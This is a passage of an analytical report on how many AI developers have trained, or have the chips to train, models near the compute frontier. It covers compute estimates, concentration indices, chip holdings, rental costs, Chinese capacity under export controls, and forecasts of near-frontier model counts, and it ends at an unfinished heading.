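| Within 1.5 OOM | 9: the same five, Zhipu, ByteDance, Mistral, Nvidia | 6: OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Zhipu |

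ByteDance, Mistral and Nvidia may not really have left the widest band, because the comparison sets their models from 2025 or earlier against a frontier run from 2026. To stay within 1.5 orders of magnitude of Astra, ByteDance needed to train a model with only 19% more compute than Doubao-pro. Mistral needed 42% more than its largest listed model, and Nvidia 65% more. It would be surprising if none of them had done that in more than a year. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is roughly two orders of magnitude below Astra, which puts it outside every band.

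The group would have shrunk much more if the training compute record had kept growing at its long-run rate. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports, the record would have risen about 13-fold in the 19 months between Grok-3 and Astra, and Claude Opus 4 would now be 1.6 orders of magnitude below it.

### Developers without a figure

Epoch AI's database page, *AI Models*, plots only models with compute estimates, so a developer can be missing from the top seven just because it discloses too little about its models.

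Anthropic is the most likely example. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its publications, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead its capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. GPT-5 showed that a model can score highly without a large training run. But Anthropic was also one of the five developers at the frontier of computing capacity in late 2025, although Epoch AI thought it was almost certainly well behind OpenAI. Its absence is therefore more likely due to a missing compute estimate than to a lack of large training runs.

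In 2024, a count restricted to models with known training compute would also have left out a developer close to the frontier. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* warned that a focus on known compute excluded notable models such as Anthropic's Claude 3. Epoch AI later estimated from benchmark scores that Claude 3 Opus was trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, within half an order of magnitude of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model on its list from that period.

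A missing compute estimate can affect the count only if the developer has no other model that qualifies. Claude Opus 4 alone puts Anthropic within one order of magnitude of Astra, so an estimate for Anthropic's newest model could only add the company to the half-order group or show that it leads. For Google and Meta, one good estimate could settle whether they are within one order of magnitude at all.

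Missing data affect counts at lower thresholds more, because smaller models attract less attention. Epoch AI says the number of published models above 10^23 FLOP could easily be four times its figures, which cover only notable models with compute estimates. But there are so few developers near the frontier that missing one or two still makes a big difference to the count.

### Why an index of model numbers gives a different answer

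Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on concentration in the AI supply chain, measures the same industry in a way that makes it look much more crowded. It uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge how far a few firms dominate a market:

index = 10,000 × the sum of each producer's squared share

The index is 10,000 when one producer has the whole market and 500 when twenty producers have 5% each. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized producers that would result in the same concentration. For developers of what the paper calls frontier models, the index was about 490 in 2025, equivalent to roughly 20 equal-sized producers.

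Many firms can compete even when nearly all of them are in two countries. By country, the index was 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to 1.8 countries with equal shares. That figure is provisional because it includes only the 23 models released through July, but concentration was also high in 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American organisations released 68. Those two shares alone give an index of about 4,040, so the full index was equivalent to at most 2.5 countries with equal shares.

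The shares in this index are based on the number of models, so a small model counts as much as a huge one. The sample also extends far below the frontier. Akimitsu counts 506 models from 2022 to July 2026, too many to be only the top-ten models that Epoch AI calls frontier. A student project, *CPSC 573 Data Cleaning Report*, found about 137 models in Epoch AI's frontier file and about 491 in its file of large-scale models, whose threshold is 10^23 FLOP, so Akimitsu's sample is probably the large-scale set. Astra used 9,400 times the compute needed to qualify for that set.

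For the 25 models on the mid-2025 list that have compute estimates, the index for their developers is 1,104 if every model counts equally, equivalent to about nine equal producers. If each model is weighted by its training compute, the index rises to about 2,340, equivalent to just over four. Grok-3 alone accounts for 37% of the compute. The exact value is uncertain because the models without estimates all belong to OpenAI and Google, but the compute-weighted count is much closer to the five near-frontier developers than to Akimitsu's 20.

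Counting only the largest models also changes the comparison between countries. China released more models than the United States in Akimitsu's 2025 sample. But American developers account for 26 of the 33 models on the list above 10^25 FLOP, which goes back to GPT-4 in 2023, and Chinese developers account for four. None of the Chinese developers came within a factor of ten of Grok-3's training compute on the central estimates.

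### How GPT-3 spread

GPT-3 is an earlier example of developers catching up with a large model. OpenAI published it in May 2020. Google's sister company DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, about seven months later, and Google surpassed GPT-3 with PaLM after an estimated 18 months. Meta published OPT-175B, its attempt to copy GPT-3, in May 2022. By August 2022, 27 months after GPT-3, roughly ten organisations had built comparable models. Most were large companies or had help from companies or governments, and probably no university or very small company had done it alone.

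Copying GPT-3 had become much cheaper by the time Meta trained OPT-175B. Its final training run cost an estimated $1.7 million, compared with about $12 million for GPT-3, mainly because newer chips did more work per dollar. Meta's core team was also smaller, with 11 people compared with OpenAI's 25.

GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, yet a similar number of developers reached its scale in the same amount of time. By mid-2025, about 27 months after GPT-4's release, eight developers on Epoch AI's list, including OpenAI, had a model trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP or more. The comparison is rough because the GPT-3 count depends on performance and design as well as compute. A developer at GPT-4's scale could still be far behind the leader, since Grok-3 had by then used 22 times as much compute as GPT-4.

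## Counting developers by the chips they can use

Some organisations that have never released a very large model have enough chips to train one. In total, about a dozen organisations have enough chips to train a model within one order of magnitude of GPT-6 Astra, while three to five have released one.

### From chips to training compute

The hardware formula for estimating a finished run's compute also shows how large a run a set of chips could support:

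training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An H100 has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Running at 40% of that speed (its utilisation) for 100 days, it performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Matching Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP in that time would take about 270,000 H100s. A run with a tenth of the compute would take about 27,000, so a developer counts as near-frontier here if it can use at least that many.

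The number of chips a developer needs depends on the assumptions. A developer that used 8-bit numbers throughout, which doubles the H100's peak speed, and trained for 200 days would need about 7,000 chips. One that reached only 20% utilisation in 100 days would need 54,000. Training for longer also gives the leaders time to pull ahead. If the compute frontier grows fivefold a year, it rises 2.4-fold in 200 days.

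Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers with the H100's. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so roughly 11,000 B200s would meet the threshold.

### What a near-frontier run costs to rent

A near-frontier run using 27,000 H100s for 100 days takes about 65 million chip-hours. In mid-October 2026, completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The run would cost about $180 million at the average rental price and $230 million at the median advertised price. A run as large as Astra would cost ten times as much.

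Few companies would rent out that many chips for only 100 days. Most large providers want a contract of at least a year, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. In April 2026, a one-year H100 contract typically cost $2.10 to $2.70 an hour with a quarter paid in advance, according to the price history published with the firm's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. At those prices, 27,000 chips cost $500 million to $640 million for the year. The developer could use the remaining 265 days for experiments it would need to run anyway.

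Large clusters of new chips can cost more per unit of compute. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI treats as about 280,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. At that rate, the cost of the 100-day run would rise to about $290 million.

A developer with the money may still have to wait for chips. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis had trouble finding even 64 H100s or H200s to rent, and half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Leading AI developers also sign four- and five-year contracts for whole clusters, which often have 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Even a cluster of 24,000 has more than twice the capacity a near-frontier run needs.

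### What the five largest users have

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much computing capacity five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The figures cover research, training and answering users.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% range | Multiple of 27,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 65 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 59 |
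| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 44 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 37 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 23 |

Even SpaceXAI had enough chips for two runs of Astra's size at once. The uncertainty could change how the five developers rank, but all of them would still be above the threshold.

The estimate for OpenAI has the firmest basis because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold. It then divides the power capacity by what each chip needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment. This is about 1,450 watts for an H100 and 2,090 watts for a GB200, which does the work of 2.5 H100s. A check based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud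 spending in 2025 gives the equivalent of 1.64 million H100s, 6% below the power-based estimate.

Epoch AI based its estimate for Anthropic on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. A rival's estimate could be biased, and this one fits poorly with reported spending. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet the memo implies that it had about three-quarters as much power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using more of Amazon's and Google's own chips.

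The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta start from the chips their parent companies bought. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief has said about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, but that half includes some of DeepMind's work for business customers. Epoch AI had to guess DeepMind's share of each half, which gave 46% overall. Meta's chips also run the systems that choose advertisements and posts, and the estimate that about half go to its frontier lab is similarly rough.

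SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because its owner, SpaceX, has published chip numbers for its Colossus 1 and 2 data centres near Memphis. Epoch AI's documentation now gives a slightly higher figure of 635,000, which allows for a one-in-three chance that part of an extension was already running by the end of the year.

### Why owning chips differs from using them

By mid-2026, SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the Colossus sites, but it had leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which left at most about 1.1 million for its own developer, SpaceXAI. SpaceX's contract with Google covered another 280,000 from October. Without further construction, SpaceXAI would then have had about 800,000, less than 60% of what SpaceX owned.

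SpaceX owns Colossus 1 but Anthropic uses it, so adding a list of owners to a list of users would count the same chips twice. Use is the better basis for counting who can train a model now, because an owner can't train on chips it has promised to someone else. Ownership is more useful for estimating who could train once the contracts end.

Renting also lets small companies qualify. The start-up Reflection AI agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month. If it pays the same price per chip as Google, it gets about 45,000 H100-equivalents, well above the threshold of 27,000.

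### Who has the rest

Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but some were not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The five developers' combined 6.1 million is 38% of the higher figure and 51% of the lower one, so they probably had less than half of the world's operating capacity. The remaining 6 to 10 million could support roughly 220 to 370 near-frontier runs at once if their owners used them for nothing else.

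The stock is also growing quickly. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s between July and September, more than OpenAI had in use at the end of 2025.

Amazon and Microsoft almost certainly have enough chips. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, each equivalent to about two-thirds of an H100. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic may have used around 58% of that capacity, which would leave nearly 400,000 H100-equivalents for Amazon and its other customers. Nobody outside Amazon knows how much its own model developers get. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta was for a time the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI.

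Specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave also own large fleets of chips, but they rent them out, often to the same few companies. Two customers provided 65% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026, and Epoch AI is almost certain that they were Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of the capacity outside the five therefore belongs to companies with no plans to train a large model of their own.

Many governments could afford a single near-frontier run at $180 million, but keeping up would be much harder. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that only a handful of states can train at the leaders' pace. They write that leading-edge costs grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At the upper rate, a government that spent $180 million this year would need $630 million next year and $2.2 billion the year after to stay equally close to the frontier. They also note that the United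 States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, so most other governments would have to rent computing power from abroad or build it almost from nothing.

### Chinese developers and export controls

Chinese organisations could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The 90% range is 1.8 to 4.8 million. The central figure is 60% more than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. It combines four sources:

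| Source of capacity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1.03 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 0.90 million |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 0.46 million |
| Smuggled | 0.45 million |

A colleague working separately also got about 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China's models would need. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates rely heavily on guesswork, especially about smuggling and foreign rentals. For example, news of a plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised the estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000.

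The rented capacity is mostly in Southeast Asia, where the largest projects include a cluster in Malaysia that Oracle runs for ByteDance, as well as sites for Alibaba and Tencent. The delay in sending data over long distances is a weak reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that Chinese companies can use this capacity for large training runs. During training, the chips constantly exchange data with each other, but engineers in Beijing only need to start the run and check on it. A reader commenting on the article suggests a more likely obstacle, Chinese rules that restrict sending user data abroad.

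US export controls explain much of the mix. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and other chips that exceeded limits on calculating speed and on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 of them before the United States restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with about 15% of the H100's calculating speed, and sold about 1.5 million of them by April 2025. Those H20s add only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. But their fast memory makes them well suited to running finished models, so the controls limited China's capacity to train models more than its capacity to run them.

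Looser export controls could quickly raise the totals. Exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so those exports would more than double ChinaTalk's estimate. In April, Chinese orders for H200s were still unconfirmed.

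The gap between the two countries is clearest at single sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimated its power capacity from the number and size of the cooling units, then worked out which Huawei chips would have been available to fill each building. They put its computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times that capacity. They found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

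At 40% utilisation, Horinger could finish a run with a tenth of Astra's compute in about five weeks. Matching Astra would take about 11 months, past the economic limit of roughly nine. The site's expansion won't change this soon, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects only 141,000 H100-equivalents there in early 2028. Export controls have therefore left Chinese companies with enough chips to train near the frontier, but have made it much harder to reach the frontier on Chinese chips at a single site.

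Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Power is a smaller problem because China has abundant energy, even though Horinger gets only about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, half of what Epoch AI assumes for a typical mix of Nvidia chips.

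Some Chinese developers are building large clusters anyway. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at one site, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that each chip is worth about half an H100, so the cluster would have about 80,000 H100-equivalents, three times the bar. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a food delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Meituan had about 38,000 H100-equivalents, above the bar, if the chips were as fast as Huawei's 910C, but about 17,000, below the bar, if they were only as fast as the older 910B.

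Chinese chips are also harder to train on than their peak speeds suggest. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes their software as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Using Huawei chips delayed the training of one DeepSeek model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. If these problems halved utilisation to 20%, a near-frontier run at Horinger would take ten weeks instead of five, which is a significant delay but not a prohibitive one.

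### Why so few of them have trained a near-frontier model

Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and the five leading developers almost certainly each have at least 27,000 H100-equivalents. ByteDance very probably does too, and Alibaba, Tencent and Reflection probably do. These 12 are a rough minimum, because Epoch AI and ChinaTalk did not try to list every company above this threshold.

Fewer developers have trained such a model mainly because most chips are used to answer users or run experiments, as OpenAI's are. If a developer used half its chips to answer users and a quarter of the rest for final training runs, it would need 216,000 H100-equivalents to have 27,000 for one run. All five leading developers had more than that at the end of 2025, but Reflection and DeepSeek's planned cluster would fall far short.

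The chips also need fast connections, because they must repeatedly combine their results during training, and a slow connection leaves them all waiting. Dina (2026) points out in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that clusters of identical chips can differ in output because of their networking and configuration. A company with 27,000 chips spread over dozens of small sites could serve many users but would struggle to train one large model. Nvidia also won't service smuggled chips.

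A near-frontier run also requires more data and skill than most newcomers have. Microsoft used 30 trillion tokens to train MAI-Thinking-1. To reach 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP with that much data, a developer would need a model with about 520 billion active parameters, 15 times as many as MAI-Thinking-1 has. Few engineers have trained models at this scale, and a mistake that wastes a month of the run would cost over $50 million in rent.

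Some companies could train a model near the compute frontier but have chosen not to, or have not finished one. MAI-Thinking-1's pre-training used the equivalent of about 1,800 H100s for 100 days, a tiny fraction of what Microsoft could have used. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 of them, but never released the model. SpaceX had enough chips at Colossus 1 for a run of Astra's size but chose to rent them out.

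## Forecasts of how many will train near the frontier

Kumar and Manning (2025) expect developers to release 14 to 16 models a year through 2028 that are within one order of magnitude of the largest training run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives three scenarios for 2030, with 3, 11 or 56 models within that range. Both forecasts count models, but their central figures correspond to about four to six developers, close to the three to five that qualify today based on the models they have released.

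### Dividing up the total

Kumar and Manning first project how much compute the world will use for AI, then divide it among models of different sizes. Their projected growth rate, 4.1-fold a year, is a weighted average of two others. Training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. In Romeo Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, total AI compute grows 3.4-fold a year, because chip capacity grows 2.25-fold and the share of it in use for AI grows 1.5-fold. Kumar and Manning give Dean's figure three times as much weight as Epoch's, a choice they call subjective.

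They then assume that developers spend 40% of this compute on training the models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, answering users and other work.

To divide the training compute among models, they looked at how developers had divided it in the past. From 2017 to 2023, the split roughly followed a simple rule:

share of training compute used by models of size m or smaller = (m / size of the largest model)^k

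Size here means training compute, and k was between about 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models within one order of magnitude of the largest use 90% of total training compute, and smaller models use the other 10%.

The largest-model share then determines how big the largest model is. In Epoch AI's database, GPT-3 accounted for 46% of training compute in 2020, Google's Minerva for 15% in 2022 and OpenAI's GPT-4o for about 10% in 2024. Kumar and Manning draw the share at random from between 5% and 50%. For 2025 onwards, they make low values more likely, so half the draws fall below about 16%, because they expect more developers to train at the largest scale.

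Their program fills each range of sizes with randomly chosen models until the compute assigned to that range runs out. It does this 1,000 times with different growth rates and shares, which gives a median and a 90% range for every count:

| Count | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models within 0.5 OOM | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
| New models within 1 OOM | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
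| All models above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| All models above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The counts by distance from the frontier cover only models released in a given year, while the counts above a fixed number of FLOP also include models from earlier years.

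### Why one count stays flat while the other climbs

The number of models near the frontier depends on three quantities:

models within 1 OOM = their share of training compute / (largest-model share × their average size)

Suppose the largest run takes 20% of the year's training compute, and runs within one order of magnitude of it take 90% and average 0.3 times the largest run's size. Then there are 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.3) = 15 such runs.

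This formula does not include the world's total compute. If the total quadruples, the largest run and all the others become four times as big, and there are still 15 near the frontier. Kumar and Manning draw the shares from the same ranges every year from 2025, so their flat near-frontier count reflects an assumption about the industry more than a finding. In Epoch AI's data, the actual count was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

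The count depends heavily on the largest-model share. In the example above, a share of 50% would mean 6 models near the frontier, and a share of 5% would mean 60. For 2024, when GPT-4o's share was only about 10%, Kumar and Manning give a count of 31, twice their figure for later years.

The number of new models above a fixed threshold rises each year because the largest run keeps growing. When k is 1, each order of magnitude below the largest run contains the same number of models, because a band ten times lower gets a tenth of the compute but its models also need only a tenth as much. At 4.1-fold annual growth, the largest run rises by 0.61 orders of magnitude a year. With 15 models per order of magnitude, each year has about nine more new models above 10^25 FLOP than the year before (0.61 × 15).

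Kumar and Manning's forecast fits a rule of thumb in which the number of new models passing 10^25 FLOP rises by nine each year. Starting from their median of 22 in 2025, the rule gives 31 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 49 in 2028. Together with the 23 models they estimate for the end of 2024, that makes 165 by the end of 2028, exactly their median. The total accelerates, but more slowly than an exponential would. A law with a fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year.

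### Epoch AI's three scenarios

Epoch AI starts its forecast with the largest training run. It estimates that run's compute by multiplying the largest cluster's cost by the computing speed each dollar buys and by the length of the run. In its median scenario, the cluster's cost grows from about $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion in 2030, and the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI then projects how many notable models developers will release each year and how many will use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It draws each model's training compute from the 2010 to 2024 distribution, adjusted to match those two projections.

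| In 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released that year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| All models so far above 10^26 FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI chose the figures of 3, 11 and 56 models near the frontier as inputs, and only the bottom row is a result. Three is the historical median, 11 comes from extending the growth of 11% a year since 2010, and 56 assumes that 18% of all notable models will be near the frontier. Epoch AI picked 18% mainly to match an earlier forecast by its own staff. All three inputs are informed guesses about how competitive the industry will be, and the rest of the calculation does not test them.

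Epoch AI checked whether there would be enough power for all this training. The median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts in 2030, half the capacity Epoch AI expects all AI data centres to have. The aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts, so total capacity would have to match the highest forecast Epoch AI found, and almost all of it would have to go to training. Epoch AI calls this plausible but unlikely. The aggressive scenario's figure of 56 is therefore better read as an outer limit than as one of three equally likely outcomes.

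At 11% annual growth, Epoch AI's median forecast reaches about 7 models near the frontier in 2026, about half of the 15 that Kumar and Manning forecast. Some of the gap may come from what they count. Epoch AI counts each new training run once, so it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. The two forecasts roughly agree on the largest run's share of all training compute, which is about 20% in Epoch AI's median scenario.

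### How well the forecasts have done

Kumar and Manning checked their method against 24 actual counts from 2020 to 2023, and all 24 fell within its 90% ranges. This is limited evidence of accuracy because they had set the ranges for their inputs using data from 2017 to 2023, which included the test years. The 90% ranges are also wide. For 2021, the method gave 5 to 34 models within one order of magnitude, with a median of 9, and the actual number was 19.

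In a harder test, Epoch AI hid the later data and predicted how many new models would pass each of four thresholds in 2024. Its predictions were off by 5 models on average with data up to 2022, and by 8.5 with data up to 2019. Errors of that size are tolerable in a forecast of 235 models, but they are as large as the near-frontier count. Epoch AI also extrapolated training compute directly in this test, so it did not check the forecast of investment.

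Both forecasts depend on a few years of data. Kumar and Manning had about one value per year since 2017 for the largest-model share, and they dropped the 2018 value of 78% as an outlier. Estimates of the share of compute that goes to training also conflict. In an economic model from Epoch AI, training's share is 90% in 2024, compared with Dean's 40%. Using Epoch AI's figures raises the forecast for 2028 from 165 models above 10^25 FLOP to 221. Giving smaller models much more of the compute, to make up for those missing from the database, raises the forecast to 359.

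Chip counts suggest that even 40% is too high an estimate of the share of AI compute spent training released models. The roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could perform about 2 × 10^29 operations in a year at 40% of peak speed. GPT-6 Astra's training compute is about 0.5% of that. If 40% of the world's AI compute went to training released models, Astra would account for just over 1% of the training total, well below Kumar and Manning's minimum of 5%. For Astra's share to reach 5%, the training of released models could take only about a tenth of the world's compute. Developers can also shrink their final runs while their research grows, as Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did with GPT-5. An overestimate of the training share probably has little effect on the model counts, because the forecast's totals appear to build on the runs in Epoch AI's database and not on a tally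 of the world's chips.

The growth rate of 4.1-fold a year also looks too high. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and the latest one-year figure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* is 2.6-fold. Total use could grow faster than capacity if the share of chips used for AI kept rising. But for use to grow 4.1-fold while capacity grows 2.6-fold, that share would have to rise by more than half every year, which cannot last long. Growth of 2.6-fold would lower the forecast only modestly. The number of models passing 10^25 FLOP would rise by about six a year instead of nine, and the total at the end of 2028 would be about 147 instead of 165.

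The forecast for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has matched the evidence so far. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2024 was 23 models, and Epoch AI found 24. Epoch AI's count had reached 33 by mid-2025. If developers kept announcing about two a month, as Epoch AI found they did in 2024, the total would have reached 45 by the end of 2025, again matching the median. The same pace would bring it to only 117 by the end of 2028, which is also inside the forecast's 90% range. The early data therefore cannot show whether the number of new models will accelerate as the forecast requires.

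It is much less clear how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24, with a range of 12 to 38. Epoch AI expected about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Only four models named so far have estimates above that threshold: Grok-3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 and Astra. If Our World in Data's December ranking still includes Claude Opus 4, seven models from other developers rank above it, which brings the known total to at least eight.

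A count of four or eight would be below the low end of both forecasts, but many of the newest leading models have no compute figure. Developers had enough chips for more runs. Twenty undisclosed runs of 10^26 FLOP would take about 580,000 H100s for 100 days, less than a tenth of what the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, but it is unknown whether those runs took place. Even with a full list, researchers would have to decide which releases to count, since GPT-6.2 Astra may be a further-trained version of GPT-6 Astra and not a new run.

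No model is known to have been trained with more than 10^27 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that two models will have passed that threshold by the end of 2026, with a range that starts at zero. Astra's estimated training compute is 6% below the threshold, a gap far smaller than the error in the estimate. One reason no run reached 10^27 FLOP earlier is that developers needed their chips for other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI researcher who estimated that such a run would need at least 200,000 GPUs at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000. OpenAI would have had to use around half of its GPUs for three months, which the researcher called "pretty irresponsible". By the end of 2025, 200,000 H100s would have been only 11% of OpenAI's capacity.

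### From models to developers

Epoch AI leaves forecasting the number of developers to future work, but model counts can be roughly converted into developer counts. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models on the mid-2025 list, which covers about 27 months, so they averaged nearly three models a year each. The rate is similar in the conservative scenario, where one or two developers produce three models near the frontier each year.

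At 2.8 models per developer, the forecasts convert as follows:

| Forecast | Models within 1 OOM in a year | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, median | 15 | 5 |
| Kumar and Manning, 90% range | 6–35 | 2–13 |
| Epoch AI, conservative (2030) | 3 | 1 |
| Epoch AI, median (2030) | 11 | 4 |
| Epoch AI, aggressive (2030) | 56 | 20 |

The number of models per developer could easily change, so a steady count of models is weak evidence of whether the industry is consolidating. Fifteen models might come from five developers or from three. A developer that trains one huge model a year would also contribute less to the forecast than one that trains four models a fifth of that size, even though the first developer is closer to the frontier.

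Kumar and Manning made low largest-model shares more likely than high ones in their forecast because they saw newcomers joining the established companies at the frontier, naming xAI, Inflection and Mistral. That assumption has done poorly, since of the three, only xAI has a known model within one order of magnitude of Astra. If high and low shares are treated as equally likely, the median forecast for 2028 falls from 165 models above 10^25 FLOP to 137.

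### Rising costs

The cost of training is the most obvious reason to expect fewer developers. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) studied 41 models that ranked in the top ten by compute at release. It calculated the cost of each training run as the electricity used plus the value the hardware lost during the run. By this measure, the cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4 cost about $40 million, and the paper projected that the most expensive model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

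That projection seems to have been close. Renting enough H100s for a run of Astra's size would cost about $1.8 billion at the average price in October 2026. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high as their own, which suggests a cost of about $900 million for Astra by their method.

Buying the hardware costs far more than a single training run. The chips and other equipment for GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million, 20 times the cost of the run, which includes only part of the hardware's price because the hardware stays useful afterwards. In Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030, even a cluster a tenth the size of the largest would cost about $20 billion. A developer can rent instead, but the cloud company then has to pay for the hardware.

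Training costs have recently grown faster than 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI now estimates 3.5-fold, which is consistent with its other figures. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year and each dollar buys 49% more chip performance every year, a developer has to increase its spending about 3.4-fold a year to stay at the same distance from the frontier. A developer that started level with the leader and kept its budget constant would fall more than an order of magnitude behind the leader in compute in less than two years. If it doubled its budget every year, it would stay within an order of magnitude for about four and a half years.

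Few companies can raise their spending that fast for long. Anthropic has managed it so far, spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an August 2026 analysis of Anthropic that concluded financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. However, the same page reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reports that in June, investment by five large American technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months. Rising costs are therefore a bigger threat to the developers half an order of magnitude behind than to the leaders.

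### If two companies take most of the chips

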